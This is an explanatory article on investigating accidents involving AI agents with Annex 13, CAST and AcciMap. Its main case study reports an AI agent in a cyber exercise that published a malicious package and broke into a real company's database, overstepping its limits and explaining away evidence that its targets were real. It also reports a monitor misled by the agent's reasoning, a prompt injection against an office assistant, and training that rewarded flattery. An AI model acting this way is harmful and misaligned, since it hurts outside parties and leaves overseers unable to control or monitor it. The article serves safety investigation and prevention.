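# Investigating accidents in which an AI agent was one of the crew

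## What investigators look for, and what an AI crew member is

A safety investigation examines an accident or near miss to prevent another. Investigators have traditionally sorted the contributors to an accident into people and equipment, but AI agents fit neither group well. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no step-by-step instruction. Its developer can copy, inspect and replace it like other software, but it also chooses what to do, and the people who work alongside it can discuss a plan and divide the work with it. When a task shared by people and an agent ends in an accident, investigators have to decide what evidence to collect about the agent and what it would mean to find that the agent erred.

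### The purpose of an investigation

The international model for accident investigation is *Annex 13* (2024), the current edition of standards that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted in 1951. It makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and requires any proceedings to apportion blame or liability to be separate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) binds investigators in its member states to the same rule.

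The separation protects candour. ICAO warns that people may stop disclosing information to investigators if statements and cockpit recordings are used for other purposes. Blame can also end an inquiry too early. Kirwan (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, recalls that after the first Boeing 737 Max accident a number of pilots said publicly that the crew should have known what to do. It took a second accident before people agreed that the design had to change.

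After a crash, investigators examine the wreckage and read out the flight recorders. They also use air traffic control recordings, witness statements, and medical examinations of the crew, or autopsies if crew members died. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American investigation agency, also collect flight logs, maintenance records and personal interviews, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The agency's human-performance specialists study fatigue, medication, medical history, training and workload, according to PBS's *A quick guide to the NTSB*. Much of this is indirect evidence of what a pilot noticed and understood, which investigators infer from what the pilot said, did and had learned.

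Investigators publish the results in a final report with four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The conclusions list the findings, which are what investigators have established, and the causes or contributing factors. ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. A contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. The list should include systemic factors as well as immediate ones, and methods such as CAST and AcciMap are designed to find the systemic ones. A safety recommendation is a proposal for preventing further accidents. A state that receives one has ninety days to report what action it will take or explain why it will take none.

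In *Removal of Causes in Final Reports*, the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, objects to the word "causes" because the paragraph under that heading is often the only part anyone reads of a report that may run to hundreds of pages. ICAO lets states list contributing factors instead. The same objection applies to AI, since a reader learns as little from "AI error" as from "pilot error".

The standard report format has no obvious place for an agent. Investigators record each flight crew member's age, licences, checks, flying experience and duty time under "personnel information", and the aircraft's airworthiness, maintenance and known deficiencies under "aircraft information". An agent has no age or licence, but its training history would belong with the personnel, and its version number and known defects with the aircraft. Since 26 November 2026 the standards have also applied to certain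 remotely piloted aircraft, but those still have a pilot at a remote station.

### The parts of an AI agent

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. Developers set those numbers by training, much of which consists of predicting existing text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, a scoring procedure rates the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, and the scores can strengthen the wrong behaviour. For example, users may give good ratings to answers that are agreeable instead of correct, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

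A model on its own only produces output. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that output into action. The scaffold first assembles the model's input, which is a system prompt containing standing instructions, followed by the user's request and any information that tools have returned. The model typically writes out its working, known as the chain of thought, and then a tool call, which requests a single action such as running a command or sending a message. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. This loop continues until the task ends or someone stops it.

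An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and history. A company may run thousands of instances of the same model at once. An instance's transcript is the stored sequence of its inputs, reasoning, actions and results. Investigators can read the transcript as a log, but the instance also relies on it while working. The numbers in the model normally stay the same during a task, so whatever the instance has learned since it started is in the text that the scaffold passes back to it.

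Even a small deployment can go wrong. In a 2024 case that Ezell and colleagues cite, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes and left the machine unusable.

### Who counts as one of the crew

A crew consists of the people and agents who share a task and can each affect its outcome through their own decisions. A decision is an agent's own if the agent chooses the action at the time, no person or preset rule has already determined it, and the action takes effect unless someone intervenes. A tool does not make its own decisions, because a person chooses everything it does. Fixed automation can act without a new instruction, but it does not make its own decisions either, because its designers have already determined how it responds to each condition.

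The simplest alternative is to treat every agent as equipment, which investigators already know how to examine. Kirwan describes earlier machine-learning tools in roughly this way, as more automation. But investigators would then look for a malfunction, and an agent can do harm while every component works as built, because it made a poor choice that they need to explain. Calling the agent a crew member describes its role in the task and implies nothing about consciousness or legal standing. Similarly, Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean flaws in an agent's observable behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind.

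The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into levels by degree of autonomy. Kirwan matches most of the levels to prototypes from a European research project called HAIKU.

| Level | Description by EASA | Example from Kirwan | Own decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Software that searches an airport's safety data for patterns | No |
| 1B | Assistance in choosing decisions and actions | Cockpit assistant that directs a startled pilot to the key instruments | No |
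| 2A | Cooperation: the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, under a preset division of tasks | Assistant that does repetitive work for an air traffic controller | Within preset limits |
| 2B | Collaboration: both work towards a common goal and can redivide the tasks in real time | Cockpit assistant that negotiates a new destination with the pilots | Yes |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a human can override it | Coordinator of drones and sky-taxis, with a human overseer | Yes |
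| 3B | The system decides and acts, and no human can override it | None | Yes |

EASA has since added a Level 0 for automated analysis with no link to decisions, as it told a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). In June 2026 it also published draft guidance for Level 3, which covers operations in which the human is remote or absent.

An AI clearly meets the definition of a crew member from Level 2B upwards. Kirwan reports that the same level emerged as the critical threshold in a debate between EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, and the American aviation regulator, because at that level people might come to regard safety as the AI's job. In April 2024 Kirwan knew of no AI system in aviation that could negotiate, change priorities or start tasks on its own initiative. Agents in other fields already develop software and make purchases.

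The autonomy level a developer assigns to an AI agent is weak evidence about an accident. Kirwan warns that developers may be inclined to classify their products low, because more autonomous systems are likely to face heavier certification. Investigators do better to classify an agent by what it did at the time.

An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a set altitude is equipment, because its designers decided its responses in advance. Autopilots fly much of a typical airline flight and matter a great deal to safety, but influence over the outcome is not enough to make a system a crew member. Investigators can ask whether the autopilot worked as designed and whether the design suited the conditions.

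The startle assistant in the table only advises. It monitors signs such as breathing and heart rate, and when it detects startle it pulses the cockpit lighting for 20 seconds to help the pilot breathe more calmly. It then uses colour to guide the pilot's attention from one instrument to the next. The pilot flies the aircraft throughout and can switch the assistant off, so it is not one of the crew. This holds only if the pilot has a real chance to disregard the advice. Kirwan calls it disingenuous for a developer to say that the human remains in charge when an AI heavily influences its user. If a person had only seconds to act and could not check a recommendation, the system in effect made the decision, and investigators have good reason to examine it as they would a crew member.

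Suppose a company runs an agent that acts and negotiates alongside the engineers who look after its servers. The agent finds that a disk is filling up and tells the engineer on duty that it plans to delete some old files. The engineer asks it to wait until a backup has finished, and the agent agrees. Later it reads on a status page that the backup is complete, and it deletes the files. But the page is an hour out of date and the backup is still running, so the company loses data. This agent was one of the crew because it proposed a plan, changed the plan after talking to a colleague, and chose when to act.

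### How an agent differs from a human crew member

Membership of the crew does not make an agent a person, and several of the differences change what an investigation can do.

- Many instances share one model. A pilot's bad habit belongs to that pilot, whereas a tendency in a model can appear wherever the model runs, on thousands of tasks in a day. The copies are identical only at the start, because each instance then receives its own instructions and builds up its own history.
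- Investigators can rerun an agent. They can restart the model from a point in the stored transcript and see what it does, as many times as they like. A pilot cannot repeat the flight without knowing how it ended. Ezell and colleagues note that reconstruction may require the same model version and runtime environment, and access to the scaffold's code.
- An agent can leave a complete written trail. Its inputs and outputs pass through the scaffold, which can store them all, including the chain of thought. A cockpit voice recorder picks up only what the pilots say aloud. But the chain of thought does not always match the process that produced the action, and companies delete records. In 2025 Anthropic's default was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default.
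- An instance has no continuing memory after its task ends, unless the scaffold saves notes. An investigator who questions "the agent" a week later may be questioning a new instance, which knows about the accident only what it reads in the transcript.
- The developer can alter the agent. A new round of training can correct a fault in every future instance, which no airline can do with its pilots. It can also leave investigators with a different model from the one in the accident. ICAO requires states to protect wreckage against loss and deterioration, and the counterpart for an agent is a preserved copy of the exact model and scaffold.

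The European Union counts anyone who took part in designing the aircraft or training its crew as a "person involved" in an air accident. The developer of an AI agent may have done both, which also makes its position unusual.

### What erred: instance, model or deployed system

"The agent made a mistake" can refer to the instance, the model, or the whole deployed system (the model plus its system prompt, scaffold, tools and permissions). In the case of the lost backup, the instance acted on a page without checking how old it was. If other instances of the same model routinely do the same, the model has a tendency that training either produced or failed to remove. The deployed system also had weaknesses, since the scaffold supplied an out-of-date page and the company had let the agent delete files without approval.

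All of these can be true at once, and investigators can separate them by changing one thing at a time. They can restart the same model from the moment before the deletion, say a hundred times. If it deletes the files in two of those runs, the accident was a rare choice by one instance. If it deletes them in ninety, the model or its surroundings made the choice likely. Investigators can then put a different model into the same scaffold. If that model also deletes the files, the page and the permissions deserve more attention than the original model's training.

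Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents somewhat differently. Their "system factors" include training data and learning methods, which shape the model, and system prompts and scaffolding, which belong to the deployed system. "Contextual factors" are the task, tools and information that an instance had. "Cognitive errors" are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, and are the causes closest to the accident.

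Their examples show how much the distinction matters. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A month later xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to an instruction that someone had added to the system prompt, which is part of the deployed system rather than the model.

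Other cases are harder to classify this way. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. The scaffold failed to filter out the instructions, and the model obeyed them. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the commands from the user's own requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

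A finding about the instance alone does little to prevent future accidents, because the instance has usually ended by the time investigators arrive and nobody can retrain it as an airline would retrain a pilot. Investigators can send recommendations about the model to its developer, and recommendations about stale data or excessive permissions to the company that deployed the agent.

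## Analysing the agent as a controller with CAST

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, is a method for analysing accidents. It treats people, software and organisations as controllers, so investigators can examine an agent and the people around it in the same terms. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the method on an accident model called STAMP.

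### Accidents as inadequate control

Older methods trace an accident back through a chain of failures. For example, water corrodes a tank, the metal weakens, the pressure rises and the tank explodes. The biggest problem with such a chain, according to Leveson in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, is that it leaves out the management decisions that set up the conditions, as well as accidents in which every part worked as built. STAMP still counts failures as one kind of cause, but it starts from safety constraints, which are conditions the system must always meet, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. An accident happens when the people and machines responsible for a constraint do not enforce it.

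The Moerdijk accident was an explosion at a Shell chemical plant in the Netherlands in June 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance when an unforeseen chemical reaction began to produce gas. An automatic system closed the exhaust to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could release it. As Leveson (2026) points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the safety devices all worked as designed until the vessels burst. Software often causes harm in the same way, while doing what its developers intended.

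In STAMP, a system is a control structure: a hierarchy in which each level gives instructions to the level below and receives feedback from it. A controller can be an operator, a program, a manager or a regulator. Control includes procedures, training and shared values as well as direct commands. Leveson draws two linked hierarchies, one for developing the system and one for operating it. A controller can act unsafely in four ways:

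- It takes an action that creates a hazard.
- It omits an action that was needed.
- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops an action too soon or continues it too long.

### Process models and local rationality

Every controller acts on a process model, which is what it takes to be true of the thing it controls. In a person this is usually called a mental model, and in a program it may be a set of variables. Feedback keeps the process model up to date, and many accidents happen when feedback is missing, wrong or late. Thomas (2020), in an introduction to the STAMP methods, separates the process model from the control algorithm, the rule by which the controller chooses an action. The distinction affects the remedy, because a controller with a wrong process model needs better feedback, while one that detects the danger and continues needs a different rule or less authority.

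At Moerdijk the operators increased the heat when the reactor was already too hot, a mistake that is easier to see in hindsight. Nobody had trained them to start up the plant, and they thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal. Their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising, so they concluded that the reactor was starting too slowly. Like the plant's designers, they believed that the liquid they were heating could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since, and nobody had repeated the tests.

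This kind of explanation follows the principle of local rationality: people do what makes sense to them given what they know and want at the time. Leveson treats phrases such as "she should have" as a sign of hindsight bias, and asks investigators to find out why the action made sense to the person who took it. Dekker warns in *The Field Guide* (2017) that broad psychological labels hide more about human error than they explain.

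The principle assumes that hardly anyone does something they expect to cause an accident. That is reasonable for plant operators, who work near the reactor and could be hurt themselves. An agent is in no physical danger, and its training may have reinforced behaviour that scored well regardless of the damage it would do elsewhere. Investigators can still ask why an action made sense to an agent, but they cannot assume that the agent expected no harm.

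### The five steps

Leveson's 2019 handbook divides CAST into five steps, which Joel Parker Henderson summarises in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*:

1. Assemble the facts. Investigators define the system, the loss, the hazard that led to it and the constraint that would have prevented the hazard. They describe the events without blame and write down the questions that the events raise.
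2. Model the control structure that existed for this hazard.
3. Analyse each component. Investigators establish what each controller contributed, what its process model was, and why its actions seemed right at the time.
4. Find flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, weak safety information, economic pressure or gradual change.
5. Write the improvement programme, which assigns each recommendation to someone and includes a way to find out whether it worked.

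Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025), data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, applied all five to an AI system in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*. The system was an algorithm that gave patients risk scores and automatically enrolled the top 3% in a programme for complex medical needs. Black patients in the programme were sicker than white patients with the same score. Engineers had trained the algorithm to predict insurance claims as a stand-in for medical need, but some groups use less care than they need.

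Walsh and colleagues placed the algorithm in the control structure as a controller, alongside the doctors, administrators and engineers. None of these people received feedback about how the algorithm's decisions turned out. Among other changes, they recommended that the algorithm predict something closer to a patient's need, such as the number of chronic conditions, and that anonymised results be published. They were wary of simply handing the decision back to doctors, who might trust the algorithm too much or share its bias.

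That algorithm did one thing, which was to score patients. An agent that chooses its own actions for hours is a harder case.

### Step 1: the facts of the Mythos 5 incident

In 2026 Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The outside company Irregular was its partner in the evaluation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Anthropic told the agent in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The agent ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released models, as is standard in such tests.

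Anthropic published an assessment of this and three similar incidents in September 2026. It numbers the agent's actions from 0 to 1,881.

| Actions | Events |
|---|---|
| 30 | The agent reaches the real internet |
| 60–69 | It decides to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software |
| 81–82 | It notes signs that PyPI is real and that publishing there would then be wrong, but concludes that it is probably in a simulation |
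| 85–560 | It tries to obtain what it needs for a PyPI account |
| 1395–1450 | It publishes the package, and 15 outside machines install it |
| 1456–1560 | It uses credentials leaked by one of those machines to enter a security company's live database |
| 1685–1881 | It works on another malicious package until the session times out |

PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them.

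The loss was that outsiders' machines ran malicious code and the agent entered a company's database without permission. The hazard was that an agent on an attack exercise could reach systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. Investigators can find the safety constraint by inverting the hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) does this for an agent that might leak data, using CAST's companion method for analysing hazards before an accident. Here the constraint is that the agent must not be able to reach outside systems. It was already broken when the session began, before the agent acted.

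The facts leave several questions to ask in interviews. Whose job was it to check that the environment was closed? What had each company told the other about internet access? Why did nobody stop an agent that had been working on the internet for hours? Leveson did the same for Moerdijk, writing out the questions investigators should have asked where the official report gave no answer.

### Step 2: the control structure

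Investigators at American Airlines draw the control structure together with front-line staff, because actual work can differ from what manuals and training describe. Palyok (2024), who manages safety systems engineering there, advises them not to pretend they know the other person's job. With an agent, the transcript shows the work as it happened, but the engineers who built and connected the exercise have to explain the rest.

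The exercise environment is at the bottom of the structure. It consisted of the practice machines and, by mistake, the internet. The agent acts on it through the test harness, a scaffold used for testing. Anthropic's testers are above the agent and the harness. They set the task and the conditions of the run, and they receive the transcript. Irregular, which built the environment, is beside the testers. All of these belong to the operating hierarchy.

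The training team belongs to the development hierarchy. It shapes the model that every instance runs on and learns from tests how the model behaves. The accident happened during one of these tests, and so inside the team's own feedback channel. A test of a new model cannot rely on the model's restraint as a safety barrier, because nobody yet knows the limits of that restraint.

### Step 3: each controller's part

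The entries for the two companies below are partly inferences from Axios, which reports that a misunderstanding between them left the environment connected.

| Controller | Safety responsibility | Process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Stay within the exercise | Everything within reach is part of a simulation | A clear statement of which systems were real or out of bounds |
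| Test harness | Carry out tool calls inside the exercise only | None of its own; its design assumed a closed network | A check on where each call went |
| Irregular | Build an environment that matches the agreed conditions | Either that the network was closed, or that access was acceptable | A connection test from inside the environment, and confirmation of what Anthropic expected |
| Anthropic's testers | Set safe conditions and stop a run that leaves them | The agent cannot reach the internet | An alert when it did |
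| Training team | Produce a model that respects limits when other barriers fail | Pre-release tests would reveal serious misbehaviour | Results from exercises with no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality |

Much of the agent's behaviour made sense given its process model. Anthropic had told it that there was no internet, the exercise it started in really was simulated, and the prompt did not list which systems were in scope. Many of Anthropic's training environments are also simulated, and Anthropic suspects that this inclines its models to assume a simulation when in doubt. When outside machines installed the package, the agent described them as scripted actors in the exercise. The Moerdijk operators similarly mistook real alarms for normal ones.

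Anthropic's first report, on 30 July, explained the incidents in much the same way and called them closer to operational failures. In September Anthropic withdrew that view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on their own statements. The agent had explained away a great deal of evidence, and in reruns, stronger signs that the situation was real changed what it wrote far more than what it did. So its decision rule was at fault as well as its process model, because it was willing to carry on at a level of doubt that should have stopped it. An investigation that stopped at the false process model would have recommended a more accurate prompt and left the decision rule unchanged.

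Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Dekker distrusts labels like these, and they become useful only when investigators find the conditions that bring on the behaviour. In one experiment that did this, researchers restarted the agent near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Engineers can act on that result, for example by repeating the limits throughout a run.

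The people in the control structure contributed mostly by omission. The testers did not halt the run, but they had little reason to watch for outside traffic while they believed the network was closed. The training team had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. The team had also left out some training tasks meant to teach the model to accept limits, which Anthropic now considers a mistake.

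### Step 4: flaws in the structure as a whole

Nothing ensured that the statement in the prompt matched the state of the network. When the network was open, the agent and anyone who read the prompt to learn the test conditions were still told that it was closed.

The organisation also failed to learn from earlier runs. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside party's system during another exercise built by the same partner, but Anthropic did not know. It searched its transcripts only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had accessed systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That search missed the January case, which came to light in August. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything either, according to Axios. If Anthropic had read the January transcript earlier, it might have closed the network before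 the Mythos 5 test.

The January case exposed another flaw, the lack of a working way to give up. The agent had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a second misconfiguration kept the harness from carrying out the command. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the session while also looking for other ways to finish. In a separate incident, an internal research model attacked outsiders after its target had shut down. When Anthropic reran that transcript with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of finding the target gone. Neither result shows that Mythos 5 would have stopped, since it seems to have been the most persistent of these models, but a working way to give up takes little effort to provide.

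Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a model that reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. When given the transcript without the agent's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's process model, so the same false belief can make both controllers fail.

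### Step 5: the improvement programme

Anthropic halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet while it reviewed its infrastructure. It has since set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards, and added monitors that stop a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Its pre-release tests now include misconfigured exercises.

The CAST analysis supports some further measures, each with a natural owner:

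- The testers and Irregular agree in writing who closes the network, and the other party tests it from inside the environment before each run.
- The engineers responsible for the harness block every destination that is not on a list of permitted systems, repeat the list to the agent during long runs, and check that the abort command works.
- The monitoring team reviews actions both with and without the agent's reasoning.
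- The testers send the training team any transcript in which a model acted outside its limits, even if no harm followed.

The programme also needs evidence that the changes work. Engineers can get some of that evidence for the harness and the monitors before the next test by leaving a connection open to a dummy system and seeing whether anything responds.

### Whether an agent has one process model

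In step 3 investigators write down what a controller believed, but there may not be a single answer, as the incident involving another model, Claude Opus 4.7, shows. The agent attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. 89% of the time it said that the company was real, and 75% of the time it said that it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

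Context matters as much as wording. Separate instances of Mythos 5, shown the incident's outputs one by one, judged 79% of them to come from real systems, whereas the agent had clearly said so in about 1% of its actions. The agent's answers also shifted abruptly at a point where the software had condensed its history to save space, although nothing in the outside world had changed. A plant operator's mental model may be vague or inconsistent, but shortening the logbook does not usually change it.

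Investigators can avoid part of the problem by looking for the belief on which the action depended. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic edited the transcript and measured how often the model still acted against the company. The rate was about 69% with no edit, about 67% after researchers added a record showing that the company was real and years old, 23% after they added a notice that access was not permitted, and zero after they added a forceful note from the operator. The action depended on the belief that the attack was authorised, and almost not at all on whether the company was real.

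Edited transcripts do not reproduce the original conditions perfectly. Sometimes the agent's stated belief changes but its action does not, as happened with Mythos 5. In that case, the accurate entry under "process model" is that the agent's stated belief does not explain what it did.

### Whether training is a control loop

Walsh and colleagues drew training as a control action from the engineers to the medical algorithm, and an agent's training can be drawn the same way. The training team acts on the AI model and gets feedback from tests. The team's process model is what it expects the AI model to do once released.

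The loop is slow, however, and it acts on the model instead of the instance, so no change in training could have affected the Mythos 5 agent during its session. Training therefore belongs in Leveson's development hierarchy, and the operating hierarchy needs faster controls of its own, such as a monitor that can stop a run. Training also sets both the agent's decision rule and the assumptions it falls back on when evidence is unclear.

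Part of the training loop runs without a person in it, so investigators should also treat the scoring procedure in reinforcement learning as a controller and check what it actually measures. The medical algorithm went wrong here because its training target was cost, while its users wanted a measure of need. The evidence of such a flaw is weaker for Mythos 5. Anthropic found training episodes in which the model excused reckless acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated, but these became rarer as training went on, and the company identified no single root cause.

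### Agents that coordinate among themselves

STAMP allows for several controllers acting on one process. Leveson lists accidents in which operators on the same task had different ideas of what the system was doing, and step 4 of CAST includes coordination among controllers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the related STPA method to a safety-analysis tool whose controllers are a language model, a layer that validates its output, a voting system, an export gate and an engineer on call. One hazard it identifies is a report being emailed before validation errors are resolved. The approach works there because the tool's designers decided in advance which parts would communicate.

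Agents may communicate in ways that nobody planned. Anthropic's simplified recreation of the Hugging Face incident included a message board where other agents had left notes. In a case like that, the planned control structure would be the wrong one to analyse. Investigators would have to reconstruct the actual structure from the transcripts, and perhaps draw several versions to show how it changed as agents joined or began to take instructions from one another. Interviewing each controller and writing a page of notes on it would also be impractical with hundreds of agents. Grouping them by model, task and available information is more realistic, though it could hide the one instance that started the chain of events.

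Agents that never exchange messages are still not independent. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved instances working alone, yet four runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for their target. In the system they attacked, the model found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. If four human testers made the same error, it would suggest a fault in their instructions, but when four copies of one model make it, the fault could equally lie in the model.

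### How well CAST performs

Leveson holds that all accidents have the same root cause, a safety control structure that was inadequate to prevent them. This claim is almost impossible to refute, because after any accident an analyst can think of a control that would have stopped it. A fairer test of CAST is whether investigators who use it find useful things that others miss.

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried CAST with its own staff. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that small groups applied the method to two real events and compared their results with the official investigations. Most of what they found was missing from the official results, including the reasons for unsafe human actions and mistaken engineering assumptions. But the groups had an expert facilitator, and no parallel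 group spent the same time on another method, so some of the gain may have come from examining the events a second time. Teams of about four or more people gave the most consistent results. Some participants found it hard to keep the analysis at the right level of detail.

Other results are mixed. In healthcare, *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* found that people learned more from an enhanced version of CAST than from the conventional technique, though they were not much more confident in their analysis. *Air Accident Analysis with AI* (Fowler, Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior, 2025) used ChatGPT to help apply CAST to a 1990 British Airways accident and reached findings similar to the official report's. This is weak evidence against the method, because the study relied on the same report for its facts. ChatGPT also mistakenly placed air traffic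 control under the flight crew's command when it drew the control structure. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist even between STPA and the older method most common in the process industry, and that many STPA teams in published comparisons were inexperienced.

Fowler and colleagues object more specifically that investigators need to add tools designed to explain why people in a system decided as they did. The Mythos 5 case supports this. CAST directed investigators' attention to the open network, the unread transcripts and the missing alert, but they had to rerun the agent to learn that a false process model was only part of the explanation. CAST also has no step for measuring how much each flaw contributed. Investigators can estimate some of this for an agent by correcting one condition at a time, but they can't run such an experiment on the misunderstanding between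 two companies.

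## Mapping causes across organisations with AcciMap

An AcciMap is a diagram of an accident's causes, arranged in levels from equipment up to government. CAST traces instructions and feedback, but an AcciMap can also include causes that are neither. For example, a governor may invite a company to test its cars in the state without having control over the company, and a rival's progress can make the company's engineers hurry without anyone ordering them to. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced the AcciMap in 1997, using the example of a truck that crashed and spilled oil into a reservoir, and later developed it with Inge Svedung.

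### Drawing the map

Rasmussen saw accidents as the product of many people's ordinary decisions more than of one person's exceptional mistake. Staff and managers adapt to pressures such as cost, and a system can drift from safe to unsafe without anyone intending it. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019), in *Models and methods for collision analysis*, describe six levels at which the decisions can lie:

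1. Government, which sets policy and budgets
2. Regulators and industry associations
3. Company management
4. Technical and operational management
5. Staff, and what they do in the course of the work
6. Equipment and surroundings

Analysts draw an Actor Map, which places everyone who shares responsibility for safety on one of the levels. They then ask what each actor did, or failed to do, that influenced the accident. They put each answer in a box and join the boxes with arrows, both within and between levels. Finally, they look for recommendations at every level. Stanton and colleagues add two levels above government, for national committees and international influences.

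AcciMap differs from CAST mainly in what its arrows mean. In a CAST control structure, an arrow represents a channel for instructions or feedback that should have existed whether or not an accident happened. An arrow in an AcciMap represents a claim that one decision or event helped cause another. Investigators use CAST to find which controls should have kept the system safe and why they did not, and AcciMap to find which decisions, at which levels, made the accident possible.

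AcciMap has no built-in list of cause types, so the map depends on the analyst's judgement, and two analysts may draw different maps of the same accident. It also shows decisions better than the reasons for them. CAST records a process model for each controller, but AcciMap has no equivalent.

### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. The system had been in control for about 19 minutes before the crash, with a safety operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the last seconds before the crash, using the car's data and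 video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an "other" object; the system treats it as stationary | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted path switches between stationary and moving along the next lane | |
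| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", at first stationary and then moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Classification returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle" directly ahead; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
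| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The driving system detected the pedestrian early enough but never predicted that she would cross. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever the classification changed, so after each change it had no record of her movement across the road.

Uber's engineers deliberately delayed braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system a second to check the hazard, or the operator a second to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when that second began. If braking within Uber's limits still could not prevent a collision, the system would only slow the car gradually, although harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

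Volvo's emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's system drove, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority.

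The operator looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's records showed no such use, and a streaming service's records showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance from watching a machine that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

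Several of the company's decisions made that lapse more dangerous. Until late 2017 Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Managers rarely checked the video of operators unless someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Departments also failed to share what they knew. Trainers taught operators to expect pedestrians to cross the road away from crossings, and operators routinely met pedestrians who did, but the software made no allowance for them.

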